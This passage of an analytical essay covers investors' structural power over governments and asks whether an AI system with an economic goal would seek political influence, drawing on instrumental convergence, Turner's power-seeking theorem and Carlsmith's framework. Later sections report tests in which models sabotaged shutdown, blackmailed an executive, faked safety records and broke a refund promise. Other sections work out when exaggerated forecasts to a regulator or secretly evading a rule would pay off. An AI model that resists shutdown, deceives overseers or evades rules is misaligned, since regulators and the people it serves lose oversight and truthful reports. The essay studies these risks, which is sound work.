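3. Owners invest when they expect a profit, and their expectations depend partly on the general climate, such as whether taxes may rise or workers may strike. Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence.
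4. A policy that damages confidence reduces investment, which hurts the officials who adopted it.
5. Officials who foresee this avoid such policies and look for ones that encourage investment.

Suppose a fund invests $2 billion a year in factories and power plants around Alder because it expects to earn 8% there and 7% elsewhere. The regional government introduces a 20% tax on profits. The expected return drops to 6.4%, so the fund invests elsewhere, and the region loses 10,000 construction jobs in the year before an election. The fund takes no position on the tax and would have left just as quickly if floods had lowered its returns. The next government may decide against a similar tax without speaking to the fund.

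Block also described what might happen to an elected government that pressed on with major reforms, drawing on cases including Chile under Salvador Allende in the early 1970s. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the country's money. Firms raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, so inflation does rise, and capital leaves the country. The government can abandon its programme or impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. Controls alarm owners further, and they stop investing. Unemployment and shortages follow, until the government loses its majority or the army removes it. Block argued that all this could happen without any owner deciding to bring the government down. He expected that some owners would usually plot as well, but thought this was superfluous.

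Chile is an awkward example for him, because the US government spent millions of dollars on covert operations against Allende. Allende's fall therefore can't show that investors' separate decisions would have been enough to cause it.

Block accepted that businesses influence government through lobbying, donations and government jobs, but he called this influence "the icing on the cake" because he thought officials would avoid anti-business policies even without it. He also thought business confidence was an unreliable guide to what business needed. It rose when Louis Bonaparte seized power in France in 1851, because he promised order, even though his coup threatened the political rights of the property owners who welcomed it.

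Lindblom, who was not a Marxist, reached a similar conclusion in his 1982 article *The Market as Prison*. When a reform makes business less profitable, investment and jobs fall without anyone ordering a punishment. Most other ways of protecting an institution from change require somebody to notice the attempt and punish it, but an owner who cancels a factory is only avoiding a loss. Lindblom called the market a prison for policymaking because officials learn not to consider reforms that would reduce investment and jobs.

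According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom held that markets depend on governments too, because they exist only under the protection of political authority. Sceptics say much the same about an AI system that relies on courts to enforce its contracts.

### When the threat loses its force

Governments regulate and spend much more than they did in 1900, which would be hard to explain if investors always had a veto. Block argues that workers push for reforms, and that the veto weakens during major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a major war, governments control the movement of capital across borders and military orders keep factories busy. An owner who held back investment would also look unpatriotic. In a depression, there is little investment left to withdraw. A threat to cut investment by a quarter puts 25 units at risk when owners invest their normal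 100 a year, but only 5 once a slump has reduced investment to 20. The veto returns as the economy recovers, and officials then tend to keep the reforms that investors will tolerate.

Skocpol's *Political Response to Capitalist Crisis* examined this theory and others against the New Deal, the reforms of Franklin Roosevelt's government in the 1930s. At first Roosevelt tried to restore business confidence. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let each industry draw up codes that controlled prices and production. The act also promised workers the right to organise, but many employers ignored this, and workers had representatives on fewer than 10% of the bodies that ran the codes. Big business got most of what it wanted, yet the economy did not recover.

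Nearly all large industrial employers opposed the Wagner Act of 1935, which gave industrial workers an enforceable right to form unions and bargain collectively. Business interests around DuPont and General Motors were by then funding the American Liberty League, which campaigned against the New Deal. Neither the employers' structural power nor their instrumental power stopped the act, and Skocpol concludes that capitalists had lost their ability to veto laws on matters they were used to controlling.

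Skocpol thinks Block's theory explains the broad pattern of the New Deal very well, but she finds it vague about what counts as pressure from workers and no help in explaining why the 1933 act failed. She attributes the failure partly to a shortage of federal officials who could plan for industry, which left businesses to run the programme themselves. The Wagner Act owed a lot to Senator Robert Wagner, who had his own expert staff and pushed ahead without Roosevelt's support until the bill was almost certain to pass. The depression weakened investors' veto, but reform still depended on someone in government who could draft a law and get it through Congress.

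### Banks that could refuse and banks that could not

In Block's and Lindblom's accounts, structural power works through what officials expect, and nobody has to use it. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (2014), Culpepper and Reinke argued that firms can also use it deliberately, and that doing so differs from lobbying. Their evidence comes from the weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when governments offered banks public money in exchange for shares.

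Healthy banks did not want the money because accepting it would make the state a shareholder and suggest that they were in trouble. Governments wanted them to take it so that weaker banks would stand out less for accepting help. Payments from healthy banks could also offset losses on the others.

On 13 October the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, presented his plan to the heads of nine major banks. The chief executive of Wells Fargo, which had avoided the worst mortgages, asked why he was there. Paulson pointed to the bank's regulators, who were in the room, and warned that they would call him the next day to say Wells Fargo was short of capital. All nine banks took the money. British ministers wanted HSBC to join their own plan, but HSBC refused and said it would go to court if they tried to force it.

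American banks could have gone to court as well. Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. Suppose two banks each earn 100 units a year, and a hostile regulator could cut a bank's domestic earnings by a tenth. A bank that earns everything at home would lose 10 units by defying the regulator, while one that earns 22% at home would lose 2.2. If joining the plan costs 5, the first bank joins and the second refuses. Culpepper and Reinke use the term "outside option" for what a bank can get by refusing a deal.

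They found the same pattern in France and Germany.

| Country | Healthy bank that objected | Share of income earned at home | Did all the major banks join? | Estimated result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo | 100% | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel | 94% | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
| United Kingdom | HSBC | 22% | No | Loss of $14 billion |
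| Germany | Deutsche Bank | 27% | No | Loss of $55 billion |

Lobbying does not explain this pattern. American banks gave politicians far more money than British banks did and had more frequent access to the Treasury, and Paulson had run the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Yet healthy American banks got a worse deal than HSBC. Culpepper and Reinke accept that years of lobbying for deregulation helped make banks too big to fail, but this was true in both countries.

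HSBC's power was also not automatic. If it had worked only through officials' expectations, British ministers would have left HSBC out of their plan from the start. Instead, they learned only when HSBC refused to join that they could not make it do so. Culpepper and Reinke call this intentional structural power, while other writers call it strategic. Culpepper and Reinke add that some instrumental power is automatic, as when a minister who hopes for a job at a bank favours banks without prompting.

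The table covers only four countries, and its last column is weaker evidence than it seems. The US government made about $3 billion from the right to buy shares, at their September 2008 price, in three banks that had not needed its help. If healthy German banks had contributed as much, Germany would still have lost about $52 billion. HSBC's refusal is good evidence that a bank can use its economic position to get out of a policy, but the size of each country's losses depended much more on how badly its weakest banks had lent than on whether its healthy banks contributed.

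### How disorganisation can be an advantage

Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, also doubts that lobbying explains the rescues. She cites a study of nearly a hundred randomly chosen issues in US politics, which found almost no relationship between money and policy change. Her own comparison of four European countries suggests that banks did best when they failed to act together.

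In 2008, Denmark promised its banks support worth 256% of GDP, and Ireland promised support worth 328%. Danish banks already had a joint fund for banks in distress, and they agreed to pay into it in return for a government promise to step in if it ran out. Irish banks approached their government singly or in pairs, never as an industry. By 2011 the Danish government had made a small profit on its rescue, while Ireland's had cost more than 22% of GDP.

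Woll compares these negotiations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a rescue costs 30 units, and without it the banks lose 100 and the public loses 200. Banks that could act as a group would rather pay the 30 than let the system collapse, so a government might wait for them to give in. But if the banks can't agree on who should pay what, waiting is useless and the government has to pay. Disorganised banks are like a driver whose steering wheel has come off. They don't have to threaten the government, because it can see that they can't swerve.

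Irish banks may simply have had less money to contribute, because the country's property crash had ruined several of them. Woll acknowledges that government misjudgements and deception by banks also added to the cost.

Woll disagrees with Culpepper and Reinke about Germany. Culpepper and Reinke emphasise that Deutsche Bank was strong enough to stay out and that its chief executive said so publicly. Woll points out that Germany's commercial, cooperative and savings banks had separate associations and little sense of a common interest, so cooperation was already weak when he spoke. If Woll is right, Deutsche Bank did not need to plan anything for taxpayers to end up paying. She also argues that structural advantage depends on perceptions and takes effect only through negotiation, so no country's outcome was inevitable.

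### Laws that nobody proposes

Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, objects that this newer research neglects what made structural power important. He distinguishes the question of why a government chose one realistic option over another, such as a voluntary bank rescue over a compulsory one, from the question of why only certain options seemed realistic. He thinks Culpepper, Woll and others answer the first question well, and he has used their approach himself. But even a perfect account of which proposals succeed would reveal almost nothing about the proposals that no politician dared to make.

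Lindblom described business leaders as always fighting for their privileges "on the edge of a battlefield most of which they long ago captured". They might lose an argument about tax rates, but nobody in government was debating whether private firms should make most investment decisions. In Alder's region, studying every vote on the size of the profits tax would not explain why public ownership of the power plants had not come up.

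Kalaitzake also rejects the view that structural power always depends on what officials believe. He compares what they do with what investors do.

| | Investors leave | Investors stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials make concessions** | Greece, 2009–12 | Germany, the Netherlands and the US cut spending, 2009–10 |
| **Officials make no concessions** | France under François Mitterrand, 1981 | Britain's stricter bank rules after the 2008 crisis |

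Greece cut spending and accepted reforms, but the interest rate on its ten-year bonds stayed between 10% and 35% for two years. Its ministers' beliefs made no difference, because investors wanted spending cuts but feared that cuts would push the country deeper into debt. Mitterrand nationalised companies and raised wages and wealth taxes until capital outflows forced him to retreat. Beliefs mattered much more in the other two cases. Germany, the Netherlands and the US could borrow very cheaply when they began cutting spending, so investors were probably not forcing them to. British officials decided that banks were exaggerating how much stricter rules would reduce lending, and went ahead with the rules.

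The Greek case shows that one government can run out of options, but not that every government would have. In July 2012 the president of the European Central Bank promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Investors believed him because the bank had enough money to keep the promise, and Spain's and Italy's borrowing costs fell. The bank never used the bond-buying programme it created to keep that promise.

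A more general difficulty with explaining the absence of proposals is that the theory is hard to refute, since any defeat for business can count as a minor one that leaves its real privileges intact. The employers who fought the Wagner Act did not consider it minor, though some later did well under it. Kalaitzake replies that the older theory predicts a persistent bias towards finance rather than victory in every dispute. That is a fairer claim, but testing it would require an independent way to tell which defeats are serious.

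### An AI in the investor's place

None of Block's five steps depends on an investor's political opinions. If an AI system ran the fund in Alder's region and sent money wherever it expected the highest return, the tax would still drive away $2 billion, and the next government would still have reason to avoid the tax. The system would have a political effect without a political motive of its own, because the officials would want to stay in office. Fear of losing investment might influence them even more if governments came to depend less on workers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

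The strength of this pressure would depend on how much the region needed the fund and how easily the fund could leave. Culpepper and Reinke's comparison suggests that an AI dispatcher has less power of this kind than an AI investor. The dispatcher works in only one region and can't move the power lines, so its position is closer to Wells Fargo's, while a system that manages money around the world is more like HSBC. But a region can go without new factories for much longer than it can go without electricity, so officials might still be very reluctant to upset the company that supplied the dispatcher.

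Woll's findings suggest that many separate systems could sometimes be harder for a government to deal with than one. If a single AI system made most of a country's loans, the government could negotiate with the company that operated it. If fifty banks used fifty different systems and all of them stopped lending in a crisis, no bank could make promises for the others. The government would probably have to guarantee the loans itself, even if the systems had no information that a negotiation was under way.

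Bargaining over a particular policy is different. HSBC had to understand the government's plan, judge how much regulators could hurt the bank, and refuse while the plan could still change. It wanted to protect its business, but it also wanted to be exempt from a particular policy. That is a political motive, at least as a means to an end, and a system with no concept of a government could not have such a motive.

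Two simpler processes might look like bargaining. Bank software with a fixed rule against accepting outside shareholders would have turned down the British plan as firmly as HSBC did, but it could not have offered to join on better terms or noticed that the minister was bluffing. Software can also learn by trial and error, as the pricing programs did, but that takes many attempts, and a government may design a bank rescue only once in a generation.

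The system's owners could also do the bargaining. A fund manager might tell a minister that the software will move $2 billion if the tax passes and that she has no authority to stop it. This could be more effective than an ordinary threat, because the minister can't hope to talk her out of it. The manager would then be strategically using a power that the software exercises only automatically.

An AI system differs from human investors in ways that could either strengthen or weaken its influence over a government. Ministers know roughly what investors want, because investors want profits and security and often say so. If an AI system's objective is obscure, ministers might make concessions that it would never have responded to, as the governments that cut spending in 2009–10 may have done with bond investors. But a regulator with access to the software could run it on a draft law to see where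 it would move money, a test that nobody can run on a crowd of investors.

Politicians can also try to persuade investors. Roosevelt courted business leaders throughout the 1930s, and Block thought patriotic feeling helped to keep owners cooperative during a war. Neither persuasion nor patriotism would affect a system that considered only expected returns, so a wartime government would have to change the system's instructions or take it over. Such a system might also give a reforming government more time. In Block's account, business confidence starts to fall as soon as the left wins an election, but the system would have no reason to react before a policy affected returns, unless it had learned from its training data that investments usually do badly after left-wing victories.

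A government can't easily replace its country's investors, but it could order a fund to use different software. Sceptics expect AI control to be revocable in this way. Changing the software would not bring back the $2 billion if the owners still wanted the highest return and the new software was just as good at finding it. The region would still offer 6.4% when the fund could earn 7% elsewhere. To keep the money, the government would have to restrict where the owners could invest, cut the tax, or invest in the region itself.

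## Whether an economic goal would lead a system into politics

A government could keep the fund's $2 billion in Alder's region by passing a law that limits where the fund may invest. The law would lower the fund's returns. An AI system that managed the fund and was built to maximise those returns might look for the best investment still allowed, but it might also try to stop the law. In that case, a purely economic goal would have given it a political motive.

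### Means that suit almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their goals from changing, whatever those goals were, unless their makers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed five intermediate goals that very different intelligent agents would probably pursue: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

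Changing the law is not on his list, but it matters indirectly because laws affect whether a system can have any of the things that are. The regulator in Alder's region could order the utility to switch the dispatcher off, require the dispatcher to count the town's jobs as well as cost, or forbid it to run the grid next door. A system that sought to survive, keep its goal and control more plants would have three reasons to care what the regulator did. It might still not interfere, because obeying the regulator could be the best way to stay switched on.

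### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador disputed this worry in *Scientific American*, arguing that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In the Facebook argument that followed, transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a reader named Elliot Olds objected that a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, and would seek power because power would help it make money.

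Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered LeCun with the example of a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 points on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button, even without hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

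LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only if people were clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to give it no safeguards. A penalty of 10 points for harming anyone would make pressing the button worth −9. He added that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Zador pointed out that people might retaliate. If they stopped the robot 5% of the time after it attacked someone, pressing the button would be worth only 0.95.

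Russell replied with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that it stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

LeCun also argued that societies have long experience of correcting bad objectives. Laws give people a reason not to steal, and they restrain corporations too, although he admitted that this occasionally fails. This is the weakest part of his case when applied to an AI system that runs markets or infrastructure. A company that can change a law for less than it costs to obey has a reason to change it instead of obeying it. Russell made a similar point about pollution, which governments can tax "unless the offender is too powerful". LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee doesn't support his case here either, because keeping electricity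 cheap is a job that never ends.

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) complained that everyone in the debate had missed the question they should have been asking, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and some beliefs about what a system's objective might be.

### What Turner and his co-authors proved

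*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answers part of this question mathematically. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

Suppose a system can obey an order to shut down, which leads to state A, or avoid the order and then choose among three other states. It stays in whichever state it reaches.

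```
start ─┬─ obey ─── A
       │
       └─ avoid ─┬─ B
                 ├─ C
                 └─ D
```

There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Obeying the order is optimal only in the 6 where state A gets the highest reward, so avoiding it is optimal in the other 18. The proof works by swapping the rewards of A and B in any assignment where obeying is best, which makes avoiding best. Each assignment that favours obeying is therefore matched by a different one that favours avoiding, and the assignments where C or D is best also favour avoiding.

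Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in state A can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that can still choose between B, C and D can expect 3/4. An agent that avoids the order therefore seeks power in their sense, which is close to power-to. They extend the result to much larger environments for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state while surviving leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour surviving.

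The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It concerns optimal policies, and the policies that real systems learn are rarely optimal. It also requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other. "Most" means most ways of reassigning the rewards, each counted equally, but designers don't assign rewards at random. The result also depends on the agent's time horizon. In the paper's main example, an agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to go either way if the rewards are random.

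Applied to politics, the theorem gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. A minimum-hours rule would only remove some of the dispatcher's schedules, not switch it off. A cost-minimiser can never do worse with more schedules to choose from, but it might gain very little. Changing a law would also take resources and might fail, whereas avoiding the order in the tree takes no resources and always works. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

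### Useful to have, costly to get

The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, a machine told to bring milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by gathering resources first.

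Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. With only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. In longer or more complicated decisions, he finds that it tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that allow more choices later, and options that keep its desires as they are. He finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources.

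The bias towards later choices is consistent with the tree. If the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of four others on later days, waiting is best unless today's prize is its favourite of the five, so it waits 80% of the time. But keeping choices open doesn't always keep the agent safe. If it can either stop or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice each time it survives, most of its possible plans involve pulling the trigger at least once.

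In Alder, these biases would conflict. Blocking the minimum-hours rule would keep more schedules open, but a political campaign leaves a lot to chance because nobody can predict how voters or a regulator will respond. The system would have a better reason to resist an order to change its objective, though even that is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationally pursuing a goal does not require an agent to preserve that goal.

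Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

### Who does the selecting

Companies choose objectives deliberately and discard software that performs badly. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that this process amounts to natural selection, which would make AI systems selfish and hungry for power, as it has made many animals. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that the process meets the minimum definition of natural selection, because systems vary, some do better than others, and their successors inherit their features. But they think it is more like dog breeding, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for obedience.

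Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that market competition need not favour dangerous products. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. They would expect real danger, however, if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

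Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication gives more reason to think AI systems won't become selfish than to think they will stay out of politics. Alder's households can't switch grids the way passengers can switch airlines. The utility's managers choose the dispatcher's next version, and they would probably prefer one whose forecasts happened to persuade the regulator. Boudry and Friederich also note that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since breeders have produced dogs that attack people. So a program could become good at influencing regulators without being selfish, because that influence served its owner.

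In a separate essay for Human Progress, Boudry addresses instrumental convergence. He observes that a chess program tries to win but doesn't resist when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. He thinks designers should give every AI system a goal that it pursues only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he still holds that natural selection is a proven source of selfishness, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

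A conditional goal might well prevent a system from resisting shutdown. It would do less to keep the system out of politics, because a system can obey every instruction and still influence which instructions people give. For example, the dispatcher could persuade the regulator to drop the minimum-hours rule by sending it an exaggerated forecast, without disobeying anyone.

### When politics would pay

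The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what would have to be true before an AI system could rationally try to take over the world. He sorts the conditions into three groups:

- **Ability to plan.** The system makes plans, carries them out consistently, and considers takeover among its options.
- **The right kind of goal.** It cares about what its actions bring about, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use.
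- **Incentives.** Takeover looks better than the best harmless alternative. This depends on how much the system would gain from success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to the steps involved, and how well it could do without taking over.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk pay too little attention to incentives, because they assume systems so powerful that takeover would be easy. He says the framework also fits milder kinds of power-seeking. Politics is much milder than takeover, and several of the framework's conditions are easier to meet. Companies lobby legally every day, and those that fail can usually carry on as before.

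Suppose the minimum-hours rule would add $6 million a year to the region's costs and has a 60% chance of passing. The dispatcher's objective covers all the utility's costs over the next ten years, so the rule would cost $60 million in total. An honest campaign would cost $1 million and reduce the rule's chance of passing to 40%. Exaggerated forecasts would reduce the chance to 30%, but there is a 10% chance that the regulator would find out and order the utility to return to manual dispatch. The utility would then lose savings of $13 million a year, or $130 million over the ten years.

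| Choice | Expected cost of the rule | Campaign | Expected cost of being caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the regulator decides | $36m | 0 | 0 | $36m |
| Lobby honestly | $24m | $1m | 0 | $25m |
| Lobby with exaggerated forecasts | $18m | $1m | $13m | $32m |

Honest lobbying is cheapest here, but exaggeration would be cheaper if the chance of being caught fell below about 4.6%. If the rule added only $400,000 a year, the campaign would save $800,000 on average and cost $1 million, so the system would do best not to campaign. A dispatcher that considered only the next hour's costs would have less than $700 at stake and no reason to campaign. Bales's distinction between narrow and broad goals matters most here, because laws take months to change.

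A similar calculation applies to evading a rule after it passes. Secretly ignoring the rule would save the utility $500,000 a month. If inspectors had a 5% chance of catching it each month, evasion would cost less than compliance as long as the fine was under $10 million. The system might also threaten to withhold something the government needs, as HSBC did with its cooperation in 2008. Often it would do better to bargain, as Barnett expects AI systems in general to do.

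Designers could make political action less worthwhile for the system by forbidding it to contact officials or heavily penalizing it for misleading anyone. Carlsmith describes the usual worry that a clever system will find a route such limits do not cover. The dispatcher might obey a ban on writing to the regulator but give the utility's lawyers a one-sided analysis. Carlsmith also argues that such routes are easier to block when a system has only a few of them. A dispatcher that can only send instructions to power plants has very few, while a general-purpose assistant that drafts the utility's letters has many.

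### The East India Company

The East India Company was a business that ended up governing. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1717 the Mughal emperor let it trade in Bengal without paying customs duties, in return for a small annual payment. Its employees abused this exemption for their private trade, which cost Bengal's rulers revenue. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, angered by this and by the company's fortifications, captured its settlement at Calcutta. The company's army defeated him at Plassey the next year and installed a replacement. In 1765, after another war, the emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where tens of millions of people lived.

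The East India Company's conquest of Bengal can be read as instrumental convergence in a human organization. The company wanted cheap textiles, and to get them it needed trading privileges, then forts and soldiers to defend those privileges, then a friendly ruler, and finally the ruler's revenue. Its directors in London often opposed conquest because wars were expensive. But Robert Clive, its governor in Bengal, expected the taxes to leave a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, which the company could use to buy goods it had previously paid for in silver.

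The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was a political body from the start, not a trading firm that gained power by accident. Its charters let it make laws for its people and punish them. By the 1680s it governed Madras and Bombay, where it ran courts, collected taxes and kept soldiers. It also fought a war against the Mughal Empire in that decade. Its monopoly was a political grant that it had to keep defending in London, and a parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had paid large bribes to protect its position.

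If Stern is right, the company isn't an example of a purely economic goal turning political, because its goals were never purely economic. It is still an example of how far trade and government can reinforce each other. The company went from running a few coastal towns to taxing Bengal, and the wish to protect and finance trade helps to explain that growth, whether or not the company already had political aims in 1600.

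The company's employees also had motives that no dispatch program would have. Many went to India to get rich, and Clive received a fortune from the ruler he helped to install after Plassey. Some wanted to beat the French. Historians cannot separate these motives from the company's commercial goal to see what that goal alone would have led to. An AI system trained on human writing might imitate such motives, but it would have no private trade to protect unless someone gave it property.

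Conditions in Bengal also made political action unusually profitable. The company had its own army, the empire around it was breaking up, and a letter to London could take six months or more. A utility in a country with working courts and a hostile press would be much less likely to profit from it. Even so, Parliament began to regulate the company's rule in 1773, tightened its supervision in 1784, and transferred the company's territories to the Crown in 1858. Sceptics can point to this as proof that control without political support does not last, although the transfer came 93 years after the grant of 1765.

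### What tests of AI models show

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in situations that resemble parts of this argument. The results depend heavily on how much the test suggested the behaviour to the model.

In 2025, Palisade Research tested something close to Russell's coffee robot. A model worked through simple maths problems and then read a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, though nobody had asked it to. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models stopped resisting. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish an assignment whose instructions conflicted. The coffee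 robot resists for much the same reason, but in these tests a clearer instruction was enough to stop the models.

In June 2025, Anthropic tested models with a business goal, telling them to promote American industrial competitiveness while they handled a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Models rarely or never misbehaved when the scenario contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

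Boudry, in Human Progress, dismisses the blackmail as role-play, arguing that every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This seems to count against Boudry's view, because a model that was only completing a story should not have behaved so differently in the two cases. But what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the scenario left it few other ways to keep its position. The 96% rate therefore indicates what models can do under heavy prompting, but is weak evidence of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

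Miles Li and colleagues separated obedience from initiative more carefully in a benchmark they published in December 2025. Each of its 40 workplace scenarios has a performance target and a rule that makes the target harder to meet. In one version of each scenario, the instructions tell the model to get the result in a way that requires breaking the rule, and in the other they only put pressure on it to meet the target. In one scenario, vaccines have to be delivered on time while drivers take the rest breaks required by safety rules, and some models faked the rest records. The 12 models' rates of rule-breaking ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. The benchmark provides better evidence than the blackmail test that an economic target can lead a system to deceive an inspector. The wide range also suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent it.

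Ordinary training can make a model dishonest. In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In one result, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% rise in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The study used small models and simulated voters, but a company that trained software to persuade regulators would be using much the same process.

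Agents that run shops have behaved in both ways. Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulation, also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it. Its instructions encouraged ruthlessness but suggested neither act. In a real shop at Anthropic's offices in 2025, AI agents wanted a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. They apologised and dropped the plan. They lost almost nothing by obeying, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done if the law had threatened most of their income.

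The AI testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how their evaluation was scored.

None of these tests gave an agent a law that it could try to change. Researchers could do this by having an agent run a simulated grid, telling it to keep costs low, and including a regulator that accepts comments on proposed rules. They could make a rule more expensive from one run to the next without mentioning lobbying in the instructions. If the agent wrote to the regulator only when the rule became expensive, and its forecasts became less accurate as the rule's cost rose, that would be good evidence that an economic goal can produce a political one. If it kept finding the cheapest lawful schedule however much the rule cost, the apolitical dispatcher would look much more realistic.
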